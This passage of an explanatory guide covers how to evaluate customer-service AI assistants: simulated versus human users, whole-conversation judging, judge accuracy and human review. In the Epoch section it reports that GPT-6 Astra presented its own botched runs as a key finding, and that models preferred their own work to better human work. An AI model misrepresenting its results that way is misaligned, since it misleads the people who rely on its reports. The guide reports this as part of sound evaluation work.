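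A simulated customer is also a poor source of satisfaction ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were higher than people's by about 55% of the scale. People also disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either verdict can be wrong, because some of τ-bench's answer keys are faulty and a customer can't see whether the refund is in the database.

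Seshadri and colleagues ran a smaller study with more varied speakers, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 retail tasks and kept GPT-4o as the agent. In a first experiment without people, they ran all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of almost nine points, which could be larger than the difference between two versions of the agent.

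In the conversations with people, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. Race and dialect coincided in this sample, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from the wording of the messages. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

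Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The human participants had often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. Some of these mistakes may come from role-play, since real customers know what they want to return. Still, a shop that studied only simulated failures would learn little about how its assistant handles confused customers.

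### Why the two studies disagree

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators make agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. In their study, American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

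The result for the hardest tasks follows partly from the design. Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty by running each task five times with a simulated customer, and the hardest group contains the tasks that failed all five times. The simulated success rate for this group is therefore zero, so any error can only understate the success rate with people. Some tasks also end up in this group by chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time with the simulator will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Each difficulty level contains only three tasks, so one misplaced task could change the result considerably. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and repeated the runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level.

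The overstatement on moderate tasks doesn't have this problem, because people could have done either better or worse than 60%. But the 60% comes from 15 simulated runs, so chance could account for a good part of the 21-point gap.

The overall averages conflict less. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at six levels from 0% to 100%, so simulated success was 50.0% by construction. American participants reached 45.2%, which means the simulator inflated success by about five points. The full retail set has more easy tasks, since the same pair of models succeeded on 67.8% of it. Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulator also overstated success on easy tasks, so the inflation would probably be larger on the full set. (The easiest group has the opposite problem to the hardest, because no group of people can score above 100%.)

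The size of the inflation also depends on the simulator. The 14-point gap in the larger study comes from the most favourable of 31 simulators, while Seshadri and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o only. The studies also tested different agents, and each had people use only one. Another difference is that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a model judge to remove conversations in which participants played their parts badly, which probably raised the success rate with people and so would tend to narrow the gap in their larger study.

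These differences can explain most of the disagreement. The evidence that simulators inflate average success is stronger than the evidence that they understate success on hard tasks. But the five-point gap is an average, and it varies between people. The simulated rate of 50.0% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single correction would make a simulator's score right for all the shop's customers.

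### Making simulators more realistic

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt asking GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. When Seshadri and colleagues asked for less politeness, calibration improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but got worse for the other two groups.

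Training models to simulate users may work better than prompting them to. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human conversations, including some in which users had reported what they were thinking. They then rewarded the models for 13 realistic behaviours, such as adding requirements late or leaving a decisive expectation unstated. On τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 agent had success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models simulated the users, compared with 63.6% when the users were people. With every simulator trained for the task, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure.

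However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the stronger agent, and the trained simulators may be less accurate than they seem.

On some benchmarks, the choice of simulator has little effect on an agent's score. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation of a GPT-5.5 agent's score across different simulating models was only 2.2 points. Even with such stable scores, the simulators could all be more helpful than people.

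*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu et al., 2026) measures whether a simulator sounds human, separately from whether the agent succeeds. A model summarises the user's goal and manner in each of 795 real conversations. The simulator then writes the user's messages, while the assistant stays close to the original conversation. Three metrics compare the simulator's variety of words with that of real users, and three use model judges to assess how human the messages seem. A simulator can score well with the judges and still use an unusual range of words. The choice of judge also affects the scores, and sometimes the ranking of closely matched simulators.

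Simulated customers may each seem believable but all behave alike, which is another fault that judging conversations one at a time can miss. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of simulated behaviour with about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, and finds that simulators fail to reproduce some domain-specific behaviour.

A simulator can also sound realistic but ask for the wrong thing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten defects into simulators, such as pursuing a different goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. They then checked whether existing measures gave the defective simulators lower scores. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten, and three other sets of measures detected five or six. The index compares averages over many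 conversations, so a simulated customer who asks for the wrong product in a typical tone may hardly change the score.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten defects with their own measures, but they had designed the defects too. Their tests also used sessions in which people and agents build things such as web apps, so the results may differ for customer service. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best on all three criteria: ranking agents correctly, matching users' overall behaviour, and staying faithful to each individual user.

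### Where simulated users are enough

Simulated users work well for regression tests. The shop can run the old and new versions of its assistant with the same simulated customers and compare the results. If the simulator is equally overhelpful to both versions, much of its bias cancels out. The bias doesn't cancel out when the change affects something the simulator gets wrong. Suppose the new version stops asking for an order number and instead waits for customers to mention it. Simulated customers often volunteer such details, so the test may show no problem, while a real customer who writes only "want to return headphones" gets stuck.

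Simulated users are also useful for testing rare cases, such as a customer who changes the request halfway through or tries to trick a shop's assistant into a second refund. The shop might wait months for enough real examples. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated users who behave in difficult ways but keep a valid goal, so a failure reflects a weakness in the agent rather than an impossible request. Such tests show that a failure can happen but don't measure how often it will.

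The shop needs to test with people to estimate what share of customers will get their refund, how satisfied they will be, and whether the assistant works equally well for different groups, but people don't have to repeat every test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could run 200 simulated refund conversations after every change and a few dozen conversations with people before each major release. It should recruit people who write the way its customers do, including those whose English differs from the simulator's.

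## Judging a whole conversation

Suppose the customer with the headphones gets six replies from the shop's assistant. The assistant asks for the order number, which the customer supplies, then promises 90 dollars back on the original card and answers a question about postage. Next it asks for the order number again, says the 90 dollars will come as store credit, and confirms the refund. The shop's policy allows either form of refund, so a judge that sees one reply at a time finds nothing wrong. It may give every reply 9 out of 10, for an average of 9, even though the customer had to repeat the order number and didn't get the card refund the assistant had promised.

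Showing the judge the earlier turns helps less if the shop still averages the scores. A judge that detects the broken promise might give the fifth reply a 3. The average then falls to 8, the same as for a conversation with six slightly clumsy replies and no broken promise.

Averaging scores across turns is nevertheless common. *MT-OSC* (2026), for example, has a judge rate the answer at each turn of several kinds of conversation and takes the mean. This makes sense when each turn is a separate question. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call such conversations episodic and argue that tests built on them overestimate how well models perform, because real users often spread a single request over several messages.

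### Defects that exist only across turns

In Luo and Gao's experience at Meta, the failures that do most damage to a conversation don't show up in any one turn. Their examples are the first three in this list:

- The assistant asks for information that the customer has already given.
- It contradicts an earlier commitment, such as the refund to the card.
- The customer asks the same thing three times, and the assistant doesn't notice that its answers aren't helping.
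- It forgets an instruction. The customer says at the start that the card no longer works, and four turns later the assistant offers a refund to the card.
- It builds on an early mistake. The assistant guesses which order the customer means and keeps using details from that order after the customer has corrected it.

A person who grades turn by turn also has to judge hypothetically whether a reply could have harmed the conversation. With the whole conversation available, the grader can look at what happened next.

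### How much the judge sees

The developer can give the judge one reply with its history, a sliding window of neighbouring turns, or the full transcript.

| What the judge sees | What it locates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One reply and everything before it | The reply that repeats a question or breaks a promise | Whether the assistant later corrected itself, and how the conversation ended |
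| A window of three exchanges | Local faults, such as ignoring the customer's last answer | Contradictions between turns that are further apart |
| The full transcript | The result, broken promises, and customers who keep repeating themselves | Sometimes the exact turn, and small faults in long transcripts |

In the shop's example, the promise is in the second reply and the contradiction in the fifth, so a window of three exchanges never contains both. Windows mainly suit conversations too long for the judge to read at once.

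Judging every reply with its full history avoids this gap but requires more reading. For six replies, the judge reads 21 exchanges in total instead of 6, and for 30 replies it reads 465 instead of 30. The judgments can be fairly accurate. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a judge compared replies that a model wrote with and without its full conversation history, and agreed with one researcher about which was better in 74 of 80 cases.

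Some evaluators save money by sampling. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) grades one random turn per conversation and leaves out the first and last, which are usually greetings. In the shop's conversation, this would mean grading one of the four middle replies, so it would find the broken promise one time in four. Over many conversations, this method gives a fair estimate of the share of bad replies, but the share of customers who get at least one is much higher. If 5% of replies are bad, independently of each other, about 26% of six-reply conversations contain a bad reply.

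A judge with the full transcript still needs the right criteria. *ToolTurns* (2026) has a judge score whole dialogues on five aspects, using a separate call for each, and combines the scores with weights of 0.30 for correctness, 0.20 each for consistency, relevance and efficiency, and 0.10 for adaptability. Consistency here means that the assistant's claims match the results of its tool calls. If the shop's payment tool reports store credit, the fifth reply is consistent, and no criterion directly covers the promise in the second. Another judge decides separately whether the assistant fully met the user's need in each subtask, so an unfinished refund still counts as a failure when the dialogue scores well for style.

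### What code can settle

A program can check some facts about a conversation without a judge, such as the final refund, the number of turns, and the time between the customer's first message and the payment. If the assistant stores each piece of information it collects, the program can also catch repeated questions by flagging any request for a field that already has a value. Without such a record, it has to compare sentences, and it may miss that "Which purchase is this about?" repeats a request for the order number. The program also can't easily distinguish a careless repetition from a sensible one, such as asking again because the customer mistyped the number.

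Turn counts are ambiguous in a similar way, since a short conversation may end with a quick refund or with a customer who gave up. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, therefore combine length with progress. They write each subgoal as a short sentence, and a judge decides which ones the agent has achieved. A program then calculates:

progress per turn = share of subgoals achieved / turns needed to achieve them

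Their other measure is the area under the curve of progress over time, which is larger when an agent achieves subgoals early. In one task about finding a reminder, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 both scored 0.20 on progress per turn, but Mistral Nemo's area was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. Mistral Nemo had called its tools before asking questions, while GPT-5 had asked first. The order matters little in a search, but the area would also be larger for a refund assistant that pays before it asks whether the card still works, so progress per turn is the safer choice for refunds.

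Both measures also depend on the customer. On easy airline tasks, GPT-4.1 reached every subgoal in its best attempt with either of two simulated customers. Its best progress per turn averaged 0.80 with an expert who gave complete information and 0.50 with a beginner who left things out. A shop that compares two versions of its assistant by turn count should make sure both served similar customers.

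### Meta's seven end states

Luo and Gao replace the overall score by asking whether the assistant completed every valid request in a conversation and, if not, what prevented it. They use the answers to assign each conversation to exactly one of seven end states, shown here with possible examples from the shop.

| End state | Example |
|---|---|
| Full resolution | The customer gets 90 dollars in the agreed form |
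| Partial resolution | The assistant confirms that a refund is due and hands the case to staff, who have to issue it |
| Invalid conversation handled well | Someone sends advertising, and the assistant politely declines |
| Unfinished conversation handled well | The customer leaves after the assistant has clearly asked for the order number |
| Capability gap only | The policy covers the request, but the assistant misstates it |
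| Knowledge gap only | The shop's documents don't cover opened headphones, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know |
| Both gaps | The documents don't cover opened headphones, and the assistant invents a rule |

Separate judges each answer one yes/no question and give their reasoning, but none of them picks the end state directly. Some look for faults in the agent, such as invented facts, wrong actions, broken procedures and failed searches. Others look for missing or conflicting business information, or check whether the agent finished the task and handed it over properly. The judges work in parallel and draw on one shared store of facts about the business, so they all grade a conversation against the same price list, for example.

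A program then combines the verdicts. It first checks whether the user's request was clear, whether the agent understood it, and whether the conversation was spam. For valid conversations, simplified versions of the main rules are:

capability gap = invented fact OR wrong action OR broken procedure OR another agent fault

knowledge gap = missing information OR conflicting information

capability gap only = capability gap AND NOT knowledge gap

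Rules of precedence determine which verdict counts when several apply. Meta can redefine failure by editing these rules, without changing the judges. But a new rule can change the reported failure rate even if the conversations stay the same, so a team that adopts the method should record which version of the rules produced each figure.

The rules also combine the judges' errors. If five judges each raise a false alarm in 3% of good conversations, and their errors are independent, the OR rule will wrongly flag a capability gap in 14% of them. The AND NOT rule can miss real cases. If the system detects 80% of capability gaps and correctly finds no knowledge gap 90% of the time, it will recognise only 72% of the conversations that have a capability gap alone. Meta therefore audits the combined results as well as the separate judges.

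The shop would have to add judges for repeated questions and broken promises to cover its own example. Luo and Gao name both among the most damaging failures, but none of the judges they list deals specifically with either. A yes/no judge for each would fit easily into the same structure.

### Whose fault an unanswered question is

Meta runs agents for other businesses. It can repair a model that ignores a delivery time in a merchant's documents, but if the merchant never supplied one, Meta can only ask for it. A single label such as "bad conversation" would be useless to both, because neither would know who has to act. Luo and Gao therefore report two rates:

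model success rate = 1 − share of conversations with a capability gap

knowledge coverage rate = 1 − share of conversations with a knowledge gap

To find missing information, the system first splits the conversation into the user's separate requests and judges each one. For example, if a customer asks about the refund, the postage and opened packaging, the system may find two good answers and one gap in the documents.

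The distinction also matters within one company. If the shop's documents don't mention opened headphones, a better model won't produce the right answer, and the person who writes the policy has to decide what it is. But neither the model success rate nor the knowledge coverage rate shows how many customers got what they wanted. If 10 of 100 conversations have only a capability gap, 20 have only a knowledge gap, and 5 have both, the model success rate is 85% and the knowledge coverage rate is 75%, yet 35 conversations have at least one gap. The shop should report that 35% as well.

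### How accurate judges are over several turns

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair has a single planted flaw. A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

The published results are Elo ratings, as in chess, for both judges and pairs. The ratings translate into a probability:

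chance that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with a rating of 1959, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1867, and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b came last with 762. The hardest flaw for the judges was answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, with a median rating of 1525. Under the formula, Gemini has a 92% chance of being right on a typical such pair, and GPT-OSS-20b has about a 1% chance. The easiest flaws were invented answers and needless refusals, with a median of 849, and GPT-OSS-20b has a 38% chance on a typical pair with one of those. The ratings leave out pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, so they don't measure a judge's accuracy over all conversations.

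They also measure more than memory across turns. Only two of the seven types of flaw, contradicting oneself and forgetting an instruction, depend on an earlier turn by definition, and these two account for 167 of the 652 pairs, about a quarter. A judge could often find the other flaws, such as a disorganised or evasive answer, from one turn and the document.

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, which helped it as a judge. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while Gemini stayed first. The researchers also checked 120 pairs and found 17 that were mislabelled or ambiguous, mostly among the hardest. They removed these 17 and the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs.

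A shop that monitors its assistant must judge each conversation on its own, without a better version to compare it with. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the judges separately score each conversation in 100 pairs from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini scored the flawed conversations more than 4 points lower than their better versions, but the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point lower. A weak judge would therefore give the shop's example almost the same score as a good conversation. The shop can test its judge in the same way, by planting a repeated question or a broken promise in 50 good refund conversations and counting how many of these flaws the judge finds.

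Chong and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether the agent achieved each subgoal. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge and took a majority vote over several runs. For conversations with a GPT-5 agent, the judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.84 on τ²-bench's airline tasks and 0.92 on ToolSandbox. The results for other agents vary more.

| Agent | Airline: kappa (subgoals) | ToolSandbox: kappa (subgoals) |
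|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |

Each figure comes from nine or ten conversations. With about 30 subgoals, one changed verdict moves kappa by roughly 0.07, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The figures are probably also too high, because the researchers counted every case that a person found ambiguous as agreement with the judge. The two lowest figures come from the agent that used the same model as the judge. The agent and judge might miss the same errors, but the samples are too small to tell.

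This judge read only the transcript, so it also can't detect a failed database change that left no trace there, as Chong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Losing the thread

Models often do worse when a user reveals a request bit by bit. To measure this, Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing tests of programming, mathematics and writing and split each one into small pieces. In one condition the model got the whole instruction at once. In another, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance across 15 models was 90% with the full instruction and 65% with the pieces, although the models could make several attempts in the second condition and got credit for the best. (The paper's headline loss of 39% must average the results differently, since a fall from 90 to 65 is 28%.)

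The researchers ran each case ten times to separate ability from reliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If a model solves a problem in five of ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 15% and raised unreliability by 112%, so the models could often still solve a problem, but much less reliably. The models tended to guess missing details, give a final answer too early, and keep relying on that answer after new information had made it wrong.

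These were models from 2025 and earlier, but newer models still have the problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Of 2,989 combinations of model and instruction, 977 (about a third) showed a clear loss, meaning that a correct answer became wrong or, in the writing tasks, the score fell by at least 0.10 out of 1. This count doesn't subtract the cases in which a model did better with the pieces. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, and a model's performance on full instructions didn't predict how much it would lose when given them in pieces. A shop therefore can't choose an assistant for long conversations from its single-turn scores.

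Li and colleagues also tested whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. They kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average. They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Part of this improvement must be luck, since each conversation got about six new attempts. For one small model, though, edited runs still improved more than unedited ones.

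Another part of the loss may come from the wording. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. For some of them, much of the loss appeared when the researchers rewrote the question as conversational clues, even if the system received all the clues in one message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also attribute the loss to the interaction between user and model rather than to a lack of ability. They reduced it by having a separate component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions.

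The shop can separate the two causes by sending its assistant the same refund request in three forms: a complete, carefully written message, a single message made up of a customer's short phrases, and those same phrases spread over five messages. Any drop in performance from the first form to the second comes from the wording, and any further drop on the third comes from splitting the request over several turns.

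Training can close much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to give the same answers when information arrived over several turns as when they had it all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

For open-ended replies with no correct answer, *TurnWise* (2026) has a judge compare a model's reply in a long conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single message. If the long-conversation replies win less than half the time, the model is losing quality over the turns. People can notice such a decline too. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), 38 people rated replies in a negotiation exercise, some written by a version of Llama 3 and some by human authors. Average overall quality didn't differ significantly, but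 the model's ratings fell as the dialogue went on while the human authors' rose. The gap widened by about 0.03 points per turn on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.6 points over the exercise. The model is old, but the result shows that an average over turns can hide a trend.

### What only the user can report

A transcript doesn't record how much effort a conversation took the customer or whether they would trust the assistant next time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues surveyed participants about such things after their τ-bench conversations. Besides judging success, participants rated the agent's efficiency, the number of questions it asked, the effort of answering them, how human it seemed, how well the conversation flowed, and whether they would use it again.

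These ratings, including those for efficiency and overall quality, had nearly the same distributions whether a run passed or failed the benchmark's database check. One reason is that very different experiences can both count as a pass, such as receiving a refund and having a request refused because the policy forbids it. Participants were also playing a part, with no real money at stake. A real customer who never received the 90 dollars would probably give a lower rating after seeing the bank statement. The database check is still useful, but a shop can't infer customer satisfaction from it.

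A model's survey answers can't replace people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and overestimated their willingness to use it again by 0.83 points on a short scale. It also slightly underestimated how often they thought the task had succeeded.

In *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (May 2026), Ding and Tan argue more generally that model judges give only a partial view of the quality of an interaction, because they favour fluent and technically correct answers. In their example, a student asks why some code plays no sound. One assistant explains that variable names must be consistent, and repeats this when the student doesn't understand how to fix the problem. Another tells the student to find the line that creates the sound and compare the two names letter by letter. Both answers are correct, but only the second responds to the student's confusion. Ding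 and Tan suggest judging transparency, consistency and refinement (whether the assistant adapts to feedback), and combining automatic checks with human assessment.

They report no experiment and didn't test whether a judge would miss the difference. A good judge might well notice it if one criterion were whether the second answer addressed what the student hadn't understood. Their argument is stronger for effort and trust, because two customers can write the same messages and feel differently about the exchange.

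The shop therefore has to ask its customers rather than wait for comments. Luo and Gao warn that explicit feedback can be rare and come mostly from a small group of users. Sending a random sample of customers two short questions, about whether they got what they needed and how much effort it took, would give more representative feedback. If the shop sends the questions a few days after the conversation, customers will also know whether the money arrived.

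## What human reviewers do, and how reliable they are

Customers can report whether the assistant wasted their time, but most don't know the shop's refund policy and can't see its database. To find out whether the assistant was right, the shop needs reviewers who know its standards. Reviewers make mistakes too, and how many they make depends on the task, although most of the experiments described so far treat people's labels as the correct answers.

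| Task | Example from the shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as good | Is a courtesy refund on day 32 a mistake? | Written criteria |
| Labelling samples | Pass or fail 200 refund conversations | Labels for testing a judge |
| Settling disputes | Rule on a conversation that two graders scored differently | A final label |
| Reading transcripts | Look for faults that nobody has listed | New criteria and checks |
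| Auditing other graders | Regrade a random sample of the judge's verdicts | An error rate for the judge |

A company may also have staff approve certain actions before an agent takes them, such as refunds above 80 dollars. This can prevent harm, but it doesn't measure quality. Staff see only the actions the agent proposes, so they don't see refunds it wrongly refuses. If a staff member blocks a second refund for the headphones, the final database is correct and the run passes an outcome check. An evaluator should still count that run as a failure, because the agent tried to issue the second refund.

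### Criteria that change during grading

Suppose the shop's reviewer starts with the criterion "explains the refund clearly" and passes a reply that promises 90 dollars "to your original payment method". Twenty conversations later, a customer with two cards asks which card that means. The reviewer now thinks that a clear reply should name the card, and that the earlier reply should have failed.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) present EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and turn them into code checks or prompts for a judge. They found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps them work out their criteria. They call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, which is a problem for any method that requires a complete rubric before grading starts.

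Criteria can keep changing after a system is in use. When a reviewer and a judge disagree at Meta, Luo and Gao don't assume either is right. The cause may be a wrong label, a faulty judge or an unclear guideline, and each needs a different correction. If the guideline changes, the judge's prompt has to change too, and scores from before and after aren't comparable.

The shop should therefore regrade its earlier conversations after each change. It also needs to avoid adjusting the criteria to suit a version of the assistant it already prefers. One way is to revise the criteria using one set of conversations, then compare the versions on a new set without changing the criteria again.

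Practitioners disagree about whether to write evaluations before building a feature. Anthropic recommends it, because two engineers can interpret the same specification differently in unusual cases. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, generally advise against it, because nobody can predict all the ways a language model will fail. They make an exception for firm constraints, such as never mentioning competitors.

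Both are right, but about different criteria. The shop knows that no refund may exceed 100 dollars, so it can write a test for that limit on the first day. It probably won't foresee that the assistant will describe store credit as "money back".

### Turning notes into checks

Husain and Shankar teach a course on evaluation, and they present their advice as opinion about what usually works. They consider error analysis the most important part of the work, and it has four steps:

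- Collect transcripts that represent how people use the system.
- Have someone who knows the subject read them and write a free-form note on each problem.
- Group the notes into categories and count them.
- Keep reading until new transcripts stop revealing new kinds of failure, with about 100 transcripts as a minimum.

They suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each transcript, because an early mistake often causes later ones. Reviewers then also don't have to decide which step caused the failure, a question on which experts often disagree.

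Suppose the shop reads 100 refund conversations and ends up with these categories:

| Typical note | Category | Count | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked for the order number again" | Repeated question | 14 | Code check on the fields the assistant has stored |
| "Four paragraphs to say yes" | Too long | 11 | Ask for short replies in the prompt |
| "Called store credit a refund to the card" | Misleading wording | 6 | Yes/no question for a judge |
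| "Refunded the wrong headphones" | Wrong order | 2 | Database comparison |

The long replies don't need an automatic check yet, because the shop had never told the assistant to be brief. Husain and Shankar advise fixing gaps in the instructions first and building automatic graders only for failures that persist. They estimate that a model judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, while a simple code check takes little work. Priorities should depend on harm as well as failure counts, since refunding the wrong order does more harm than a long reply.

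A language model can suggest categories once a person has written notes on 30 to 50 transcripts, but Husain and Shankar warn against letting it do the first reading. In their example, users complain about "lag" and the model files the complaints under "performance issues", so the team overlooks a recurring problem with slow responses. The model's categories also need checking, because it might group "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", though they need different fixes.

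One hundred transcripts are enough to find common failures but not all rare ones. A failure that occurs in 2% of conversations has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 100, and a 45% chance in a sample of 30. Reviewers can find more failures by choosing unusually long conversations or ones with complaints. But such a sample doesn't show how common each failure is, so the shop needs a random sample for that.

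New failures also appear as the system and its users change. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 new transcripts every two to four weeks, or after a major change, and 10 to 20 a week in between.

### One expert or several

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final decision on quality. For a support assistant, this might be the head of customer service. This avoids long disputes and ensures that one standard is applied.

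With only one expert, nobody finds out when the expert is wrong or the criteria are unclear. Anthropic considers a task well designed if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a team can't test this with one person. The shop's head of customer service could set the criteria and label the conversations, and a colleague could label 50 of the same ones without seeing the first labels. Any differences would show which criteria need clearer wording.

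But agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can fall while the labels get better. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations contain a broken promise. Two careless reviewers who flag nothing agree on all 100 but miss every broken promise. After training, each finds seven of the ten. If their misses are independent, they now disagree on about four conversations, so their agreement drops to about 96% even though their labels are better.

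Husain and Shankar also warn against outsourcing error analysis, because outsiders don't know the product or its users well enough. But an outside company recruited the people who labelled OSWorld-Pro, the test of agents that operate a Linux desktop, and their labels were very consistent. When Wang and colleagues compared two people's independent labels, kappa was between 0.85 and 0.99 for each of their four questions. The labellers had passed tests and practised on sample tasks, and they were answering narrow questions such as whether a step completed a subgoal. Outsiders can do this kind of labelling well, but working out which questions to ask is much harder to delegate.

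### From a minute to 20 hours

The time a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to read. Husain and Shankar suggest spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, which allows 36 to 90 seconds each. That is enough to judge a short reply against a familiar policy. For a whole conversation, the reviewer has to remember earlier promises. For an agent's run, the reviewer also has to compare the agent's messages with the tool results, and if there are several agents, also work out what each one knew when it acted.

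Labelling every step takes far longer. In OSWorld-Pro, it took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 person-hours for 305 tasks, an average of over 16 hours each. Those runs can have hundreds of steps, so a refund with ten steps would take much less. Even so, the shop would do better to have people pass or fail whole runs, and label individual steps only when it needs to test a judge that grades steps.

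Better software can save some of this time. Husain and Shankar recommend a review screen that shows the transcript beside its result, such as the email the customer received or the change in the database. The reviewer can then check whether the customer got the refund without interpreting the tool calls. Husain and Shankar report that teams with their own review tools improve their systems about ten times faster, but this is their impression and they didn't measure it.

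### Grading professional work

For some work, the only trustworthy grader is a person who knows the job. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got one attempt, no human help and about as much context as a new employee would get.

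The score was the share of items the work satisfied on the rubric Epoch uses for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items.

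The graders need to know the subject. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who only checked whether the report had a key finding might have passed the report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports hand-graded results for six models, including two newer ones. None reached the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the hand-grading, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

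The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had used them as graders, they would have picked the wrong winner in those cases. Human graders can be biased too, for example by expecting less of a model. A company that compares employees' work with a model's should therefore hide from graders who did which, as METR did with its maintainers.

The Remote Labor Index also relies on human comparison. Its developers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, give agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which reviewers judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

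A panel of 40 judges produced the first results, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for the model.

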